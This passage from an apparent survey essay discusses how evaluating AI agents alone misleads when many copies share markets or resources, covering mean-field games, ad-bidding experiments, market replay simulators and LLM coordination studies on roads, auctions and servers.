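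In an experiment in Rawat's survey, the less exploitable policies scored lower, as with the two shops. Simulated agents on a line earned more for staying near the population's average position, while random shocks moved the whole population. One algorithm trained policies that remembered past averages, and another trained policies without memory. Over ten runs, the policies with memory had lower exploitability (60 against 87) but also a lower average return (−1,187 against −1,021).

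### Populations that are not infinite

With only ten drivers, one driver's choice noticeably changes the travel time. If six are on A and four on B, the logged time for B is 52 minutes, but a driver who switches from A becomes the fifth on B and needs 60. Switching therefore saves 8 minutes, not the 16 calculated from the log. With a thousand drivers, one switch adds less than a tenth of a minute to the time on B.

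Two kinds of theorem connect the infinite game to finite ones. Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games*, explains the first kind, which shows that under suitable conditions a mean-field equilibrium policy is an *ε-Nash equilibrium* of the N-player game. This means that no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone, and ε goes to zero as N grows. The second kind, which is harder to prove, shows that the equilibria of the finite games approach the mean-field equilibrium. For one class of games, Rawat cites a bound on exploitability proportional to 1/√N, so halving the bound takes four times as many agents.

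The predicted score can be inaccurate even when ε is near zero. If each of N drivers picks a road by tossing a coin, none can gain by always taking one road, so ε is zero for every N in this game. But the split is rarely exactly even, so the average trip takes 60 + 40/N minutes instead of the predicted 60. Ten drivers average 64 minutes, and a thousand average 60.04.

Other games may need far larger populations. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (2024) warns that the theory will have little practical impact wherever a good approximation requires an astronomically large number of agents. The size of a real population can also change within a day. In *Population-Size-Aware Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Games*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) give the example of taxis in Manhattan, where a handful may be working at midnight and several hundred in the rush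 hour. In a simulated taxi market, a policy trained for one number of taxis did badly with other numbers, and training one policy on data from many numbers also failed. Li and colleagues got better results from a network that took the number of taxis as an input and generated a separate policy for each size. A policy's score in a simulator with a hundred agents is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with ten or ten thousand.

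### Copies of one model

The standard theory assumes that agents are identical, anonymous and affected by independent chance events. Copies of one AI model are closer to identical than people are, although their users may give them different goals. Laurière describes games with several populations, each with its own rewards, which can represent groups of copies with different goals or a market with several competing models. The anonymity assumption fails if others can recognise an agent and treat it differently, as when drivers cut in front of a make of car that always gives way.

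Independence is the assumption that copies are most likely to violate. In the mean-field limit, the drivers' coin tosses average out. But if all the copies rely on the same faulty traffic report, their errors do not. Suppose each of N copies picks B half of the time, and any two copies' choices have correlation c, where 0 means independent and 1 means always the same. The average trip then takes

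60 + 40 [ 1/N + c(1 − 1/N) ] minutes

With c = 0 and a million copies, the average drive takes 60 minutes. With c = 0.1 it takes 64, the same as for ten independent drivers, and adding more copies does not shorten it. With c = 1 the copies all take the same road each day and spend 100 minutes on it, although each road gets half of the traffic over a year. Experimenters have begun to measure such correlations among language models.

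A constant bias is easier to handle because the calculation of μ^π already includes it. If every copy independently picks B 60% of the time, that preference is part of π. Errors that change from day to day but affect all copies together require a model with *common noise*, in which a shared random event z also affects the population, so μ itself is random. An evaluator can then average the score over many draws of z. Running a million copies through a single day may measure that day precisely, but it gives only one draw of z.

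### One large player

A single user of a navigation app has a negligible effect on μ, but the company behind the app shifts μ when it updates the app, because the update changes every user's policy at once. According to *Nonlinear Open-Loop Mean field Stackelberg Stochastic Differential Game* (2025), Huang extended mean-field games to include a *major player* whose influence does not shrink as the number of *minor players* grows.

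Suppose a company routes a share *a* of the drivers in the city with the ring road, and everyone else chooses freely. Before the release, all drivers use road A, where the trip takes 100 minutes, the same as on the ring. Every routing policy therefore scores −100 on logged data. But the company can help its customers by sending half of them round the ring. Road A then takes 100 − 40*a* minutes, and the customers' average falls to 100 − 20*a*. If the company routes half of all drivers, its customers average 90 minutes, while the other drivers take 80 because they all use road A.

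The company gains from this policy only because it is large, and a test with one car would never reveal the gain. Its customers have the same reason to leave as the planner's drivers did, and if enough of them leave, the gain disappears.

Theorists solve such games in two ways. In a *major–minor* game, the company and the small players each best-respond to the other's policy. In a *Stackelberg* game, the company commits to a policy first, and the small players then reach an equilibrium among themselves. The Stackelberg version probably suits a company that releases a model and leaves it unchanged for months while others adapt. The major–minor version is a better fit for a rival that updates as often as the company does.

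If the small players have several equilibria, the answer also depends on which one the company expects. Laurière distinguishes an optimistic company, which plans for the equilibrium that is best for it, from a pessimistic one, which plans for the worst. An evaluator could report the deployment score under both assumptions.

These models are much harder to solve than ordinary mean-field games. *On Convergence Rates of General N-Player Stackelberg Games* (2025) describes the Stackelberg version as a control problem with fixed-point problems nested inside it, because each policy the company considers leads to a different equilibrium. Laurière knew of no numerical method for major–minor games in general continuous settings.

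Researchers have solved some special cases by simulation. Rawat describes work by Mi and colleagues in which a government learns to set taxes while 1,000 households learn to respond. Output per person under the learned taxes was four times that under a standard formula for optimal taxation, and 19 times that under the 2022 American income tax schedule. Gains of that size are implausible for a real economy, so they probably result more from the design of the simulator than from the taxes.

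### Households that learn from prices

Macroeconomists have long modeled large populations in which no individual affects the aggregate outcome. A household can reasonably take interest rates and wages as given because its own saving does not move them, but the combined saving of all households determines both. *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats models of this kind as a special case of mean-field games.

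The usual assumption is that households have *rational expectations*, meaning that their forecasts match the model's own predictions. Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, points out that under this assumption, someone who wants a mortgage would have to forecast the wealth distribution of the entire economy, because future interest rates depend on it. Economists' best computational methods struggle with that problem, and Moll concludes that real households don't solve it. They are more likely to forecast prices directly, perhaps by learning from past prices.

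Learning from the past can go wrong when everybody does it. Moll revisits a model by John Muth, who proposed rational expectations in 1961. Suppliers decide how much to produce before they know the price, so a high expected price leads to a large supply and a low actual price. Without random shocks, the model reduces to

p = −k pᵉ

where p is the price, pᵉ is the price that suppliers expect, both measured from their normal level, and k is the strength of the supply response relative to that of demand.

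Suppose k = 0.5 and last year's price was 10 above normal. If all suppliers expect that price again, this year's price will be 5 below normal. A lone supplier who understands this can correctly forecast −5. But if every supplier adopts that forecast, supply falls and the price ends up 2.5 above normal. Zero is the only forecast that stays correct when everyone uses it. If suppliers keep using last year's price, their forecasts approach zero when k is below 1, but their errors grow every year when k is above 1.

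Yang and colleagues compute an equilibrium in which households learn from simulated prices. Each household knows its own budget and how its income varies, and chooses how much to consume from its wealth, its income, current prices and the general state of the economy. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It simulates the economy under the current policy and finds the price that balances supply and demand in each period.
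2. It updates the distribution of wealth, which determines the next period's price.
3. It calculates how well the policy serves a household facing those prices.
4. It improves the policy as if the prices would stay the same, then starts again.

The fourth step improves the policy while holding the environment fixed, and the next simulation replaces the environment. Rawat explains that the program holds the environment fixed with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction to ignore the policy's effect on prices when calculating the improvement. Without that instruction, the algorithm would adjust the policy as though all households had agreed to act together to influence prices, and so would solve the planner's problem instead of the households'.

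On one graphics processor, the method solved a standard model of saving and investment in about 55 seconds. It took about 75 seconds to solve a model in which households lend to one another and the interest rate has to balance borrowing with lending. A 2010 comparison project had dropped a model of the second kind because no team could solve it.

The method is fast partly because it limits the information households can use to make decisions. They see current prices but not the distribution of wealth, so the result is a *restricted perceptions equilibrium*, in which households follow the best policy that uses only this information. In the saving model, the results closely matched a rational-expectations solution, and letting households remember earlier prices hardly changed the results.

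Yang and colleagues do not present this as a realistic account of how people learn. They claim it is partly immune to the Lucas critique, because households learn new price patterns when a government changes its rules. But households' expectations are reliable only for conditions they meet often. A saving agent trained in such an economy could score well in ordinary years, when its forecasts match the prices that everyone's saving produces, but have little basis for predicting prices in a rare event such as a financial crisis.

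## Evidence from advertising auctions, trading and online marketplaces

Online advertising is a large market where programs do much of the bidding. Platforms run thousands of auctions a second, and what an advertiser pays depends on what others bid. Alibaba and Meta have both published live results for bidding agents they first trained on past or simulated auctions.

### Bidding at Alibaba

When a shopper searches Alibaba's marketplace, ads compete for places among the results. The platform ranks them by multiplying each bid by a score for relevance and similar factors. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2018) trained agents to set the bids. Every hour, an agent receives the ad's remaining budget and recent figures for clicks, costs and sales, then chooses a multiplier α. For the next hour, the ad's bid is α times the predicted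 probability that the shopper will buy. The reward is the value of the purchases, and each episode is one day of 24 hourly steps.

Training took place in a simulator that reran logged auctions with different bids. The log contained complete records for every ad, so the simulator could calculate which ads would have won, but it had to predict whether shoppers would have bought. An agent that chose its bids auction by auction improved purchases per unit of cost by 250% on the day it was trained on, but reduced them by 10% on another day. An agent that decided once an hour improved them by 120% on the training day and 99% on the other. Neither agent had taken part in either day's auctions, so rivals could not have reacted to them, and the first agent's drop came entirely from overfitting and differences between the days.

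The live tests compared the hourly agents with the platform's existing method, which sets a bid for each keyword:

| Live test | Purchases per unit of cost | Purchases per click | Cost per click | Return on investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten ads with no keywords in common | +35.04% | +23.11% | −5.16% | +21.38% |
| A thousand competing ads, each agent rewarded for its own sales | +6.29% | +3.12% | −3.36% | +26.51% |
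| The same thousand ads, with a shared reward added | +13.01% | +12.62% | −0.74% | +39.12% |

Adoption may explain the drop from 35.04% to 6.29%. Rawat attributes the drop to the competition that each agent ignores, while Zhao and colleagues say only that competition could be the reason. But the two tests used different sets of ads. The larger test ran on 5 February 2018, and the paper doesn't give a date for the smaller one or explain how its ten ads were chosen. The choice of ads matters because individual results ranged from a loss of 9.8% to a gain of 65.2%. (Their simple mean is 29.3%, so the published average is probably weighted.) The gain in return on investment was also larger in the test with a thousand ads. If competition had removed four fifths of the method's benefit, that gain would probably have been smaller too.

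The last two rows make a better comparison because the ads and the day are the same. In the last row, each agent's reward also included a term for how all the agents did together. An agent whose bids had no effect on the other ads would have nothing to learn from that term. Adding the term roughly doubled the gain, which is evidence that the agents' bids had been hurting each other's results. Nearly all of the extra gain came from a larger share of clicks leading to a purchase, perhaps because agents left some shoppers to ads that suited those shoppers better. The extra gain doesn't seem to have come from lower bids, since the cost per click fell by less than it did without the term. The comparison covers only one day, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

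The hourly agents for the ten ads gained 99% in simulation but only 35% in the live auctions. Errors in predicting purchases could easily account for most of this large shortfall. A shortfall would also be expected if the rest of the platform had reacted to the agents, but ten ads that did not compete with one another probably provoked little reaction.

### Bidding at Meta

Meta's bidding agent spends an advertiser's budget over a campaign, making a decision every minute. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the market as a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities depend on the bidding policies of all competing campaigns. Those probabilities are held fixed in training, so rivals do not adapt to the new policy there.

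The existing agent was a formula with about two dozen adjustable numbers. To collect data, the company added random noise to the agent's bids on a small part of the traffic, which lowered performance by about 0.5% and produced a log of about 200,000 week-long campaigns. The learning algorithm adjusted the formula, with a penalty that stopped it from assigning high values to bids unlike those in the log.

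In Meta's simulator, the tuned formula gained more than 0.5%. Two live tests followed, each lasting a week and covering about 50 billion ad impressions. The first, before launch, tested the tuned formula against the old standard, and the tuned formula gained 0.17% (95% confidence interval 0.05% to 0.30%). The second, after launch, tested the old formula against the tuned one, which was now the standard. The tuned formula was ahead by 0.16% (0.03% to 0.27%).

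The second test is unusually informative because a much larger share of advertisers was presumably using the new formula by then. If the formula's advantage had depended on few advertisers using it, the gain should have shrunk, but it hardly changed. However, the uncertainty on the difference between the two results is about ±0.17 percentage points, as large as the gain itself. Both tests also compare groups that bid in the same market, so neither would detect a price rise that hurt everyone equally.

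A small response is also plausible here because the new policy stays close to the old one, and if rivals respond smoothly, a small change in policy produces a small change in the environment. Korenkevych and colleagues say this closeness also limits how much their method can gain. Alibaba replaced a simple method of setting bids, while Meta adjusted a formula that its engineers had already tuned heavily, so the difference between 35% and 0.17% doesn't show that Alibaba's approach to rivals works better than Meta's.

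### Replaying a market

A company that wants to test a trading strategy usually starts with *market replay*, also called backtesting. A stock exchange keeps an *order book* for each share, which lists the prices at which people have offered to buy and sell. A *limit order* sets the worst price its sender will accept and stays in the book if nobody matches it. A *market order* trades immediately at the best available prices. The *spread* is the gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell, and the *mid-price* is halfway between them.

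Jerome, Palmer and Savani (2022), in *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies*, describe a replay that works roughly as follows:

1. The simulator picks a moment in a past trading day and rebuilds the order book as it stood then.
2. The strategy looks at the book and places or cancels orders.
3. The simulator adds these to the book and matches any that can trade.
4. It submits the historical orders and cancellations that arrived before the strategy's next decision.
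5. It updates the strategy's cash and shares, then returns to step 2.

*How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) prints an order book that shows which effects replay includes. The highest offer to buy is at $585.33. There are 200 shares for sale at $585.94, 200 at $585.98 and 200 at $586.10. If the strategy buys 400 shares, it pays $585.96 on average, the cheapest remaining share costs $586.10, and the mid-price rises by 8 cents. Replay captures these effects because the purchase removes the 400 shares from the simulated book.

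The simulation becomes unrealistic at step 4. The next historical seller chose a price after seeing shares on offer at $585.94. In the simulation, the strategy has already bought those shares, so a real seller might ask for more, or guess that a large buyer has arrived and wait. But the simulation replays the recorded order at its original price and time. The order refills the book, and the strategy can buy again as if its first purchase had not affected other traders.

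Replay is exact if the strategy places no orders. Jerome and colleagues also consider it accurate for small orders, because they assume these hardly affect what other traders do next. They warn that this assumption fails when the strategy accounts for too much of the trading.

How small is small enough? Traders usually split a large purchase into many small orders, and a well-documented regularity, the *square-root law*, describes how far the whole purchase moves the price. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, give it as

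I(Q) = σ · Y · (Q/V)^β, with β ≈ 0.5

where Q is the number of shares bought, V the day's total volume, σ the share's daily volatility and Y a constant of about 0.5. For a share with a volatility of 2%, buying 0.01% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.01%, and buying 1% of it moves the price by about 0.1%. A strategy that expects to earn 0.5% on each trade can ignore either effect. One that expects 0.05% can ignore only the first.

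Because price impact grows with the square root of order size, cutting an order to a hundredth of its size reduces its impact only to a tenth. Small orders can also add up when many copies of an agent trade at once. Suppose a hundred copies of one trading agent each buy 0.01% of the day's volume in the same share, and the market treats this as a single large purchase. The price then moves by 0.1%, ten times as much as one copy would have moved it. A replay with a single copy would not show this effect, even if the developer kept the orders small.

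Researchers still use replay. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026), a study of trading agents, replays historical order books and acknowledges that this leaves out how other participants would adjust their quotes.

### Simulated traders that react

The alternative is to fill the market with programs that respond to the current order book. Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019) introduced *ABIDES*, an open-source simulator for this purpose, in which tens of thousands of agents can send orders to a simulated exchange with realistic delays. Researchers can run the same trading day twice, once with an order for a million IBM shares and once without it, which is impossible in a real market. Each simulated trader has its own source of random numbers, so the extra order changes another trader's behaviour only by changing the market that trader sees.

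Balch and colleagues used ABIDES to compare the two methods. For the replay, they took an hour of recorded orders and inserted one market order for twice the quantity available at the best price. They repeated this at 100 times for buying and 100 for selling. The price jumped, then drifted back towards its recorded path. For the interactive version, they created 100 simple traders who bought or sold at random, each with a noisy estimate of the share's value. A single large order again made the price jump, but it then settled at a new level.

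They suggest several reasons for the lasting change. The large order emptied part of the order book. It also changed how many shares the other traders held, and therefore what they would pay for more. Some of these traders accepted the current price when it was good enough, so the price change affected their later trades.

A strategy that still has shares to buy would therefore look cheaper in replay than in the interactive market. This supports the usual view that replay is too optimistic, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much, because the interactive order differed in size, taking everything within 1% of the best price, and the simulated traders followed an invented share value instead of the recorded day. Balch and colleagues conclude that neither method is clearly better. Large orders in real markets tend to cause a price shock that fades gradually, and in some models part of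 it is permanent.

Interactive simulation lets every market participant react, but the modeller must assume how they do so. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) simulates 100 traders of four types. Momentum traders follow the trend, noise traders act at random, market makers post offers to buy and sell, and contrarians buy after deep falls. In this simulator, market makers amplify a crash the most and contrarians drive the recovery, but both roles follow from rules that the modeller chose. Jerome and colleagues call models of this kind notoriously hard to calibrate, and prefer replay for that reason.

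Some recent simulators start from market data instead of types of trader. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (2025) generates artificial prices by directly modelling order flow and its effect on the price, without modelling the whole order book. It still describes realistic market simulation as notoriously challenging.

In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) use two years of data on four American shares, ending in December 2025, to estimate how often each kind of order arrives, given the spread and the balance between buyers and sellers at the best prices. In the older model they build on, a large purchase moves the price while it is under way but doesn't affect how the market behaves afterwards. They therefore added a running total of recent buying minus selling, in which older trades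 count for less, and made later trades tend to go in the opposite direction. The price then rises steeply at first and more slowly afterwards, and partly falls back once the buying stops. They warn that a simulator that ignores the effect of the user's own trades "overstates profits and understates risk". But they built this reaction into the model to match a known pattern, so it can't reveal kinds of response that nobody has observed yet.

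Nigmatulin and colleagues tested whether the reaction would appear without anyone programming it. They used five neural networks trained only to predict the next message in an exchange's data feed, much as a language model predicts the next word. They inserted purchases and sales, each made up of 100 small orders, into the markets these networks generated, at a pace of 10% of the market orders. They ran every test twice. In one run, the network received the inserted orders as input. In the other, the orders still removed shares from the book, but the network's input did not include them. Comparing the two runs separates other traders' reactions from the mechanical effect of removing shares. Historical replay, which cannot react to inserted orders, served as a control.

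The price responded in all 25 combinations of network and share. The exponent β was between 0.63 and 1.21, compared with about 0.5 in real markets. Doubling a purchase doubles its impact when the exponent is 1, but increases it by only about 41% when the exponent is 0.5. After a real purchase ends, its impact soon falls to about two thirds of the peak, and later to about half. The researchers found no such decline in the generated markets and tentatively attribute this to the networks' short memory. An agent trained there would have no reason to pause and let the price recover, although pausing can save money in a real market. An agent can therefore also learn the wrong policy from a simulator that reacts, and the simulator's errors don't necessarily make the strategy look better than it is.

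### Seven AI systems competing for users

A benchmark for question-answering systems measures how often each answers correctly. A company that sells such a system also cares how many people use it, which depends on the alternatives. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) simulated such a market with seven language models and 500 factual questions.

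The researchers first scored every model on all the questions. They then created ten simulated users, each with preferences over the models. At every step, five users received a question, chose a model according to their preferences, with a little random exploration, and adjusted those preferences according to whether the answer was correct. Six models competed for the first 100 steps, and a seventh joined for the next 100. The seventh was Qwen3, the most accurate model, in one scenario and DeepSeek V3.2, which had middling accuracy, in the other.

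As a reference, Kim and colleagues calculated a "fair share" proportional to each model's benchmark score. The table compares it with the share of questions each model received after the seventh had joined:

| Model | Benchmark score | Benchmark-implied share | Share when Qwen3 joined late | Share when DeepSeek joined late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | 60.2 | 28.9% | 36.0% | 57.8% |
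| Kimi K2.5 | 42.5 | 20.4% | 29.4% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 27.7 | 13.3% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.6 | 13.2% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.2 | 9.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.8 | 8.1% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 14.4 | 6.9% | 6.4% | 4.2% |

Qwen3 ended with twice the share implied by its benchmark results when it was present from the start, and a quarter more than the implied share when it joined late. Kimi K2.5 ended above its implied share when Qwen3 joined late and below it when Qwen3 was present from the start. Order of entry matters because a user who gets a few correct answers from one model goes back to it, and then has fewer chances to discover that another is better.

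The sizes of these gaps are less informative than they seem because the fair share is itself an assumption. If every user learned which model was most accurate and always chose it, Qwen3 would get 100% of the questions, and its 57.8% would look too low. Much of the gap is therefore the difference between two rules for turning accuracy into choices. The gap before DeepSeek's entry is also overstated. Qwen3 had 51.6% of the questions then, and Kim and colleagues compare this with its fair share among seven models, including DeepSeek, which gives a gap of 22.7 points. Among the six models present, its fair share was 33.3% and the gap was 18.3 points.

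Ten is also a very small number of users, and the shares are all multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with a single run of 500 choices. Repeated runs might well have put the lower-ranked models in a different order. Price, speed and habit would also influence real users, while these users judged only whether an answer was correct.

The benchmark's accuracy figures remain correct, since the models answer as well in the marketplace as they did in the test. But it would be a mistake to use accuracy to predict market share, because that reward depends on which competitors are present and when they arrived.

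### Language models in a double auction

Instead of simulating a market full of copies of an agent, an evaluator might assume that trading will reach equilibrium. Vernon Smith's laboratory experiments, published in 1962, made this a reasonable assumption for people. Smith used a *double auction*, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices and anyone can accept the best offer on the other side, as on most stock exchanges. The participants knew only their own price limits, yet over a few rounds their prices approached the level at which supply equals demand.

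Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated one of these experiments with language models. Eleven buyers each had a maximum price and eleven sellers each had a minimum, both spaced evenly from $0.75 to $3.25. Each market had five rounds of up to 300 turns, and every trader could trade one unit per round. Supply equals demand at $2.00, with six trades per round, and the largest possible combined gain is $7.50 per round. All traders in a market used the same model, and the researchers ran each market ten times.

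| Traders | Trades in round 5 | Average price in round 5 | Price dispersion, round 1 | Price dispersion, round 5 | Share of possible gains, round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8% | 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |

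Price dispersion is the typical distance of a trade from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. Only the smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini, improved steadily, as people did, and it still performed well below them at the end. In its worst round, GPT-5.4 realised 36% of the possible gains, or about $2.70 of the $7.50.

Most of the models' offers improved on the previous one by a single cent. Such small steps protect the trader's profit if somebody accepts, but closing a $1 gap takes a hundred of them, and the round may end first. GPT-5.4 mostly waited until the gap had almost vanished. Gemini accepted offers across a gap of about 50 cents, so it traded more often but at scattered prices. Struski and colleagues admit that a higher limit on turns might have produced more trades, but reply that a slow market still wastes gains on the way to equilibrium.

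Five rounds are too few to tell whether the models would eventually reach equilibrium, and the human figures seem to come from one session, while the models' figures are averages of ten. Even so, an evaluator who assumed equilibrium would have overestimated the traders' combined gains in every market. GPT-5.4's average price was below the equilibrium price of $2.00, and the other two models' averages were above it. Struski and colleagues also conclude that, in research on pricing algorithms, a price above the competitive level is weak evidence of collusion if the same models miss that level without colluding.

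The experiment did not measure how a model scores in a fixed environment, because no model traded alone among people or among traders whose strategies had settled. A model that holds out for the best possible price might do well against impatient humans and badly against its own copies, but the study did not test models and humans in the same market.

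## Language-model agents that share roads, servers and other limited capacity

Agents can interfere with each other without trading, by using the same road or computer. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tests language models on two roads like those in the routing example, where a trip takes 20 + 80x minutes if a share x of the drivers uses the road. It also tests people on these roads, first without the agents and then alongside them.

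### One sentence of warning

Each group had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini, running without extended reasoning. A random draw assigned the copies to roads on the first day, and each copy then chose its own road every morning until day 60. The prompt included the rules, the copy's own road and travel time for each of the previous five days, and an instruction to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. The researchers compared four traffic broadcasts, with ten runs of each.

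| Broadcast | Average trip in minutes | Agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96 | 96% |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 | 69% |
| A tip naming yesterday's emptier road | 64 | 54% |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it and congest that road | 95 | 4% |

An even split would give an average of 60 minutes, and 50 drivers choosing by coin toss would average 60.8. Without a broadcast, nearly all the agents left the road that had just been slow, so the crowd kept switching roads. With the warning, about 96% of them used the same road day after day.

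Suppose 47 agents are on the crowded road and three are on the other. The trip on the crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would be the fourth on the other road, where the trip would take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes. It would save about 69 minutes, so this split is not an equilibrium. Even so, the crowding persisted in all ten runs, which the researchers continued to day 100.

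An agent that stays on the crowded road learns nothing about the other road. But missing information can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers added yesterday's travel times on both roads to the warning, the average fell only to 86 minutes. In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching roads or crowding one. These reasons may not show how the model actually reached its choice, but they are consistent with each agent avoiding the empty road because it expected the others to fill it.

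A test of a single agent would probably have missed the problem. In a log of evenly divided traffic, both roads take about 60 minutes, so the agent scores about 60 whichever broadcast it reads. A log of the agents' own traffic would reveal the error, but the obvious correction, taking whichever road was emptier, fails when every copy adopts it. In five further runs, the researchers replaced the warning with plain travel times on day 31. That day, 96% to 100% of the agents chose the road that had been emptier, and the average trip took 94 to 100 minutes. The average fell to about 70 minutes over the following days.

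Warning only some of the agents produced the shortest trips. In groups of 20, where the unwarned agents saw the previous day's travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five, 69 with ten, 80 with fifteen and 95 with all twenty. Agents that see travel times choose the emptier road about 70% of the time, and warned agents choose it about 4% of the time. If 30% of the group is warned, about half of all the agents therefore take that road (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%).

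### Other models on the same roads

Let f be the share of drivers who choose the road that was emptier the day before. Over many days, the average trip takes

60 + 160 [ (mean of f − ½)² + variance of f ] minutes

A group can therefore lose time by favoring the same road every day, or by varying its choices too much from day to day. Ezaki and colleagues use this formula to explain why the warning did less harm to two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both chose the emptier road about a quarter of the time under the plain tip, and the warning lowered that to 13%. This stronger preference added 12.5 minutes for Claude and 10.7 for Gemini, but their choices also varied less, which saved 9.8 and 5.4 minutes. Overall, the warning added about 3 minutes for Claude and 5 for Gemini.

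Reasoning had mixed effects. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before choosing, its average trip under the warning fell from 91.5 minutes to 70 at low effort and 75 at medium effort. But agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at the default reasoning setting even when they received only the tip, averaging 92 minutes per trip. A developer could not have predicted this from the older model's results.

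### People and agents together

For comparison, 240 people played the game in twelve groups of 20, for 40 days, with a bonus of up to £2 for short trips. Six groups saw yesterday's travel times and six saw the tip with the warning. Their trips averaged 62.0 and 61.8 minutes respectively, about what they would have if each of the 20 people had tossed a coin to choose a route. The groups reached this balance with members who behaved differently from one another. Some people followed the tip nearly every day and others nearly always avoided it, whereas 98 of 100 agents in groups of the same size followed it on fewer than a tenth of the days when they received the warning.

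The researchers then mixed people and agents in 24 more groups of 20, all with the tip and the warning. The people knew that AI controlled some of the players, but not how many.

| Agents in the group | Agents' average trip | People's average trip | Average over everybody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| 5 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 66.5 | 57.2 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 80.2 | 43.5 | 71.0 |
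| 20 | about 96 | – | about 96 |

Here the environment did respond to the agents' policy. In the groups with 15 agents, people took the emptier road 62% of the time in the first few days and 95% in the last ten. Because people adapted, the group's average stayed well below 96 minutes, but the agents still took 80 minutes while the people took 44.

A trial with five agents would have shown them doing as well as the people. In the groups with ten agents, the agents' trips were already nine minutes longer than the people's, but the overall average would still have looked normal. The rows do not cleanly compare adoption shares, because the researchers first filled the groups that needed more people and ran the all-human and all-agent groups at other times. Those problems do not affect the gap between people and agents within a group, since both drove on the same roads on the same days.

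### Copies that give the same answer

In the mean-field example with coin-tossing copies, the average trip depended on how often the copies chose alike. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured this for 16 language models and about 300 people. They asked twelve open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, in three versions. The first asked only for a valid answer, the second rewarded matching an unseen partner's answer, and the third rewarded differing from it. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

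| Aim | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models did adjust to the aim, and when the aim was to differ, they often wrote in their reasoning that an obscure answer would be safer. But copies that look for an obscure answer in the same way will often find the same one. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced agreement, but the models still agreed more often than people did. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average. When the aim was to differ, agreement ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3.

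A test of one model at a time would count any valid city as correct, so a model that always names the same valid city would get a perfect score. Two copies of that model would fail every time they needed to name different cities.

### A server that has recovered

The warning on the roads was a forecast that turned out to be false. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari found in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) that agents can also waste capacity when the information they share is correct. In their experiment, 16 agents each have four rounds to finish one job on server A or server B. B can process two jobs per round. A is down for the first two rounds and can then process six per round, but the status report is two rounds late, so it still lists A as unavailable in the last round. If a server receives more requests than it can process, a lottery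 decides which ones it accepts.

The agents first have to discover that A is working again. Giving them a short description of how A might recover, instead of a reminder of rules they already knew, reduced missed deadlines by 29 percentage points for GPT-6 Luna and by 37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. To study what happens after the discovery, the researchers scripted the first three rounds. Nine jobs remained for the final round, and each agent saw a record showing that A had just processed a request.

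If m agents request A and b request B, the number of jobs completed is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

If all nine agents choose A, six jobs finish and B is unused. If seven choose A and two choose B, eight finish. All nine choosing A is not an equilibrium, because each agent succeeds with probability 6/9 but would certainly succeed if it alone moved to B. However, the agents can't see each other's choices and have no information about which two should go to B. If they have identical prompts and each independently chooses A with probability p, the expected number of completed jobs is at most 7.40, reached at p ≈ 0.74.

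None of the five models reached that level. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent almost every request to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent two thirds of its requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88 jobs. The record helped Sol, which completed only 2.12 jobs without it. It barely changed the totals for Luna and Haiku in this test, because about half of their requests went to A even without it.

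A single agent with the same record would have finished its job at either server and scored 100%, but when nine copies all choose server A, each has a 67% chance of finishing.

### Different numbers for different agents

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number between 0 and 1 to the prompts, without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed in the final round.

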